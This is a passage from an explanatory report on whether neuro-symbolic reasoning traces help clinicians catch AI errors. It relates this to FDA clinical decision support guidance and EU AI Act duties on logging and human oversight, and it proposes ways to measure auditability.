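None of these experiments tested the trace of a rule-based program. Research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues comes closer, because it compared models that people could see into with models that they could not. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reports that, among the 3,800 participants in that research, those who saw a transparent model were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes. The probable reason was too much information. The participants were not clinicians treating patients, but the result is a reason not to assume that an accurate account of the computation will make errors easier to see.

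Stan and colleagues note that a decision tree ten levels deep can overwhelm a reader even though every branch is visible. They also cite Kliegr and colleagues' review of 20 cognitive biases that can distort how people interpret rules. For instance, readers may focus too much on one number in a rule, or look only for rules that support a conclusion they have already reached.

Checking also takes time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A log of 40 rule applications may faithfully record the system's reasoning, but a physician in a busy emergency department is unlikely to check each one. Clinicians can also defer too little, as when they dismiss alerts out of habit.

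A trace could start with the few facts the conclusion depends on and let the reader open the rest. For the diagnosis of flu with a rib fracture, the most useful line might be "pneumonia excluded because the chest scan was clear". A physician who knows that scans can miss pneumonia would see at once which assumption to question.

### When people can correct the system

Explicit concepts and rules give people something specific to correct. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiment, for example, one labelled image of each digit was enough to correct most of DeepProbLog's concepts.

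Corrected rules can also improve a system's behaviour. In Guo and colleagues' LogicGuard, one language model plans a task and another checks the plan against logical constraints. After a failure, the system adds a constraint to prevent the same mistake. This raised the share of completed tasks on a standard test from 47% to 72% and cut failed actions from 23% to 4.5%.

These gains show that correcting a concept or rule can work, but not how often a physician would notice that one needed correcting. A language model found LogicGuard's corrections, and the digit labels did not come from someone reading a trace.

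### The FDA's condition: an independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs fall outside the legal definition of a device. The agency first issued this final guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the later version, which lists four conditions in the statute, all of which the software must meet:

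1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and not rely primarily on them.

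Software that fails a condition generally counts as a device and comes under FDA oversight, but failing does not make it illegal. The guidance is not binding.

A symbolic trace is well suited to meeting the fourth condition because it can show which facts and rules produced a recommendation. In one of the guidance's examples, which resembles MYCIN, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this software if it meets the other conditions. If the same software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it remains a device.

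For neuro-symbolic systems, the first condition often matters more than the fourth. A program that applies rules to a radiologist's written findings may qualify for the exemption, but one that uses a neural network to analyze the scan does not, however clear its later reasoning is. This distinction is sensible because a symbolic trace cannot show whether the network interpreted the image correctly.

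Urgency can also rule out the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers time-critical decisions under the fourth condition, because a professional may not have time to review the basis for the advice. The guidance does not define "time-critical", but in one of its examples, software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours is a device.

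The statutory test is what the software is intended to let a professional do. The statute sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that professionals must catch, so a reasoning trace could support an exemption without any evidence that it helps them find errors.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that the Act prescribes no particular explanation method, so neither neuro-symbolic reasoning nor any rival technique is compulsory. Four of its articles bear directly on traces:

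- **Article 12:** the system must be able to record events automatically while it operates.
- **Article 13:** the hospital or other organisation using the system must receive enough information to interpret its output and understand its limits.
- **Article 14:** people must be able to oversee the system, override its output and stay aware of automation bias.
- **Article 86:** people significantly affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

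Article 86 applies to a separate list of uses. The list includes emergency triage but not most diagnostic software.

Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as 2 December 2027 and the second to as late as 2 August 2028. Developers need to check the amended text for the date that applies to their product.

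The table compares these requirements with what a symbolic trace can offer.

| Requirement | What the trace supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| FDA: independent review | The facts and rules behind the advice | Evidence for the rules, and enough time to review them |
| Article 12: logging | The rules that ran and any constraint they broke | Times, software versions and a record of the neural network's input |
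| Article 13: information for users | A way to interpret one output | Test results, known weaknesses and instructions |
| Article 14: human oversight | Something specific to question | Trained staff with the authority and means to intervene |
| Article 86: explanation | The main steps of the system's reasoning | What the human decision-maker did, in plain language |

A trace comes closest to satisfying the logging duty. Stan and colleagues recommend that each record also include a timestamp, the version of the knowledge base and digital fingerprints of the input and output. These additions would let an investigator find out which rules were in force when a patient received bad advice, even if nobody read the log at the time.

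Human oversight is the hardest duty to meet with a reasoning trace, because it depends on what people do. In the trial in Pakistan, trained physicians were free to ignore the AI but still missed errors.

An explanation for a patient also has to do more than list the rules. Guo and colleagues cite interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation that distinguish explaining how a system works from explaining why its decision is appropriate. MYCIN's log could show that a rule forbade tetracycline for a young child, but not the reason for the rule.

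### Measuring auditability

Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation and found few that tested people. They recommend user studies, or tests designed around auditors, for high-stakes systems. They also propose measuring three properties of the explanations:

- **Fidelity:** how closely an explanation matches the system's behaviour.
- **Coverage:** how many of the system's decisions it can explain.
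- **Stability:** whether similar inputs lead to similar explanations.

Guo and colleagues likewise call for standard measures of faithfulness, which they call "process fidelity", and of logical stability across similar cases.

These measures are necessary, but they can't show that an auditor would catch a mistake. The car that labels every pedestrian as a red light could score perfectly on all three, because its trace matches its computation, covers every decision and is the same for every pedestrian. Stan and colleagues therefore also recommend testing the whole path from raw input to symbols.

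Measuring clinicians' trust is a poor substitute for these tests. Guo and colleagues report that trust rose from about 67% to 94% when neuro-symbolic explanations replaced purely neural ones. They describe the finding as replicated across several studies but cite only one. Higher trust is useful when the system is right, but if trust rises equally for wrong answers, clinicians will catch fewer errors.

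Some clinical experiments already use methods that would suit a better test. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers secretly replaced the explanations in ten cases with faulty ones, made by shuffling the factors and their stated contributions. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians in a simulated intensive-care unit wore eye-tracking equipment while they assessed six patients with sepsis. Eye tracking can show whether a physician looked at an explanation, but not whether they understood it.

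A test of auditability could combine these methods. Researchers would plant four kinds of error in a set of cases: a misread concept, a wrong rule, an invalid step, and a trace that doesn't match the computation. Some auditors would see only the system's answers, others a full symbolic trace, and others a short version they could expand. The researchers would count the errors each group found, the correct answers it rejected, and the minutes it spent per case.

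To have a chance of spotting the misread concepts, auditors would also need access to the original scan or clinical note.
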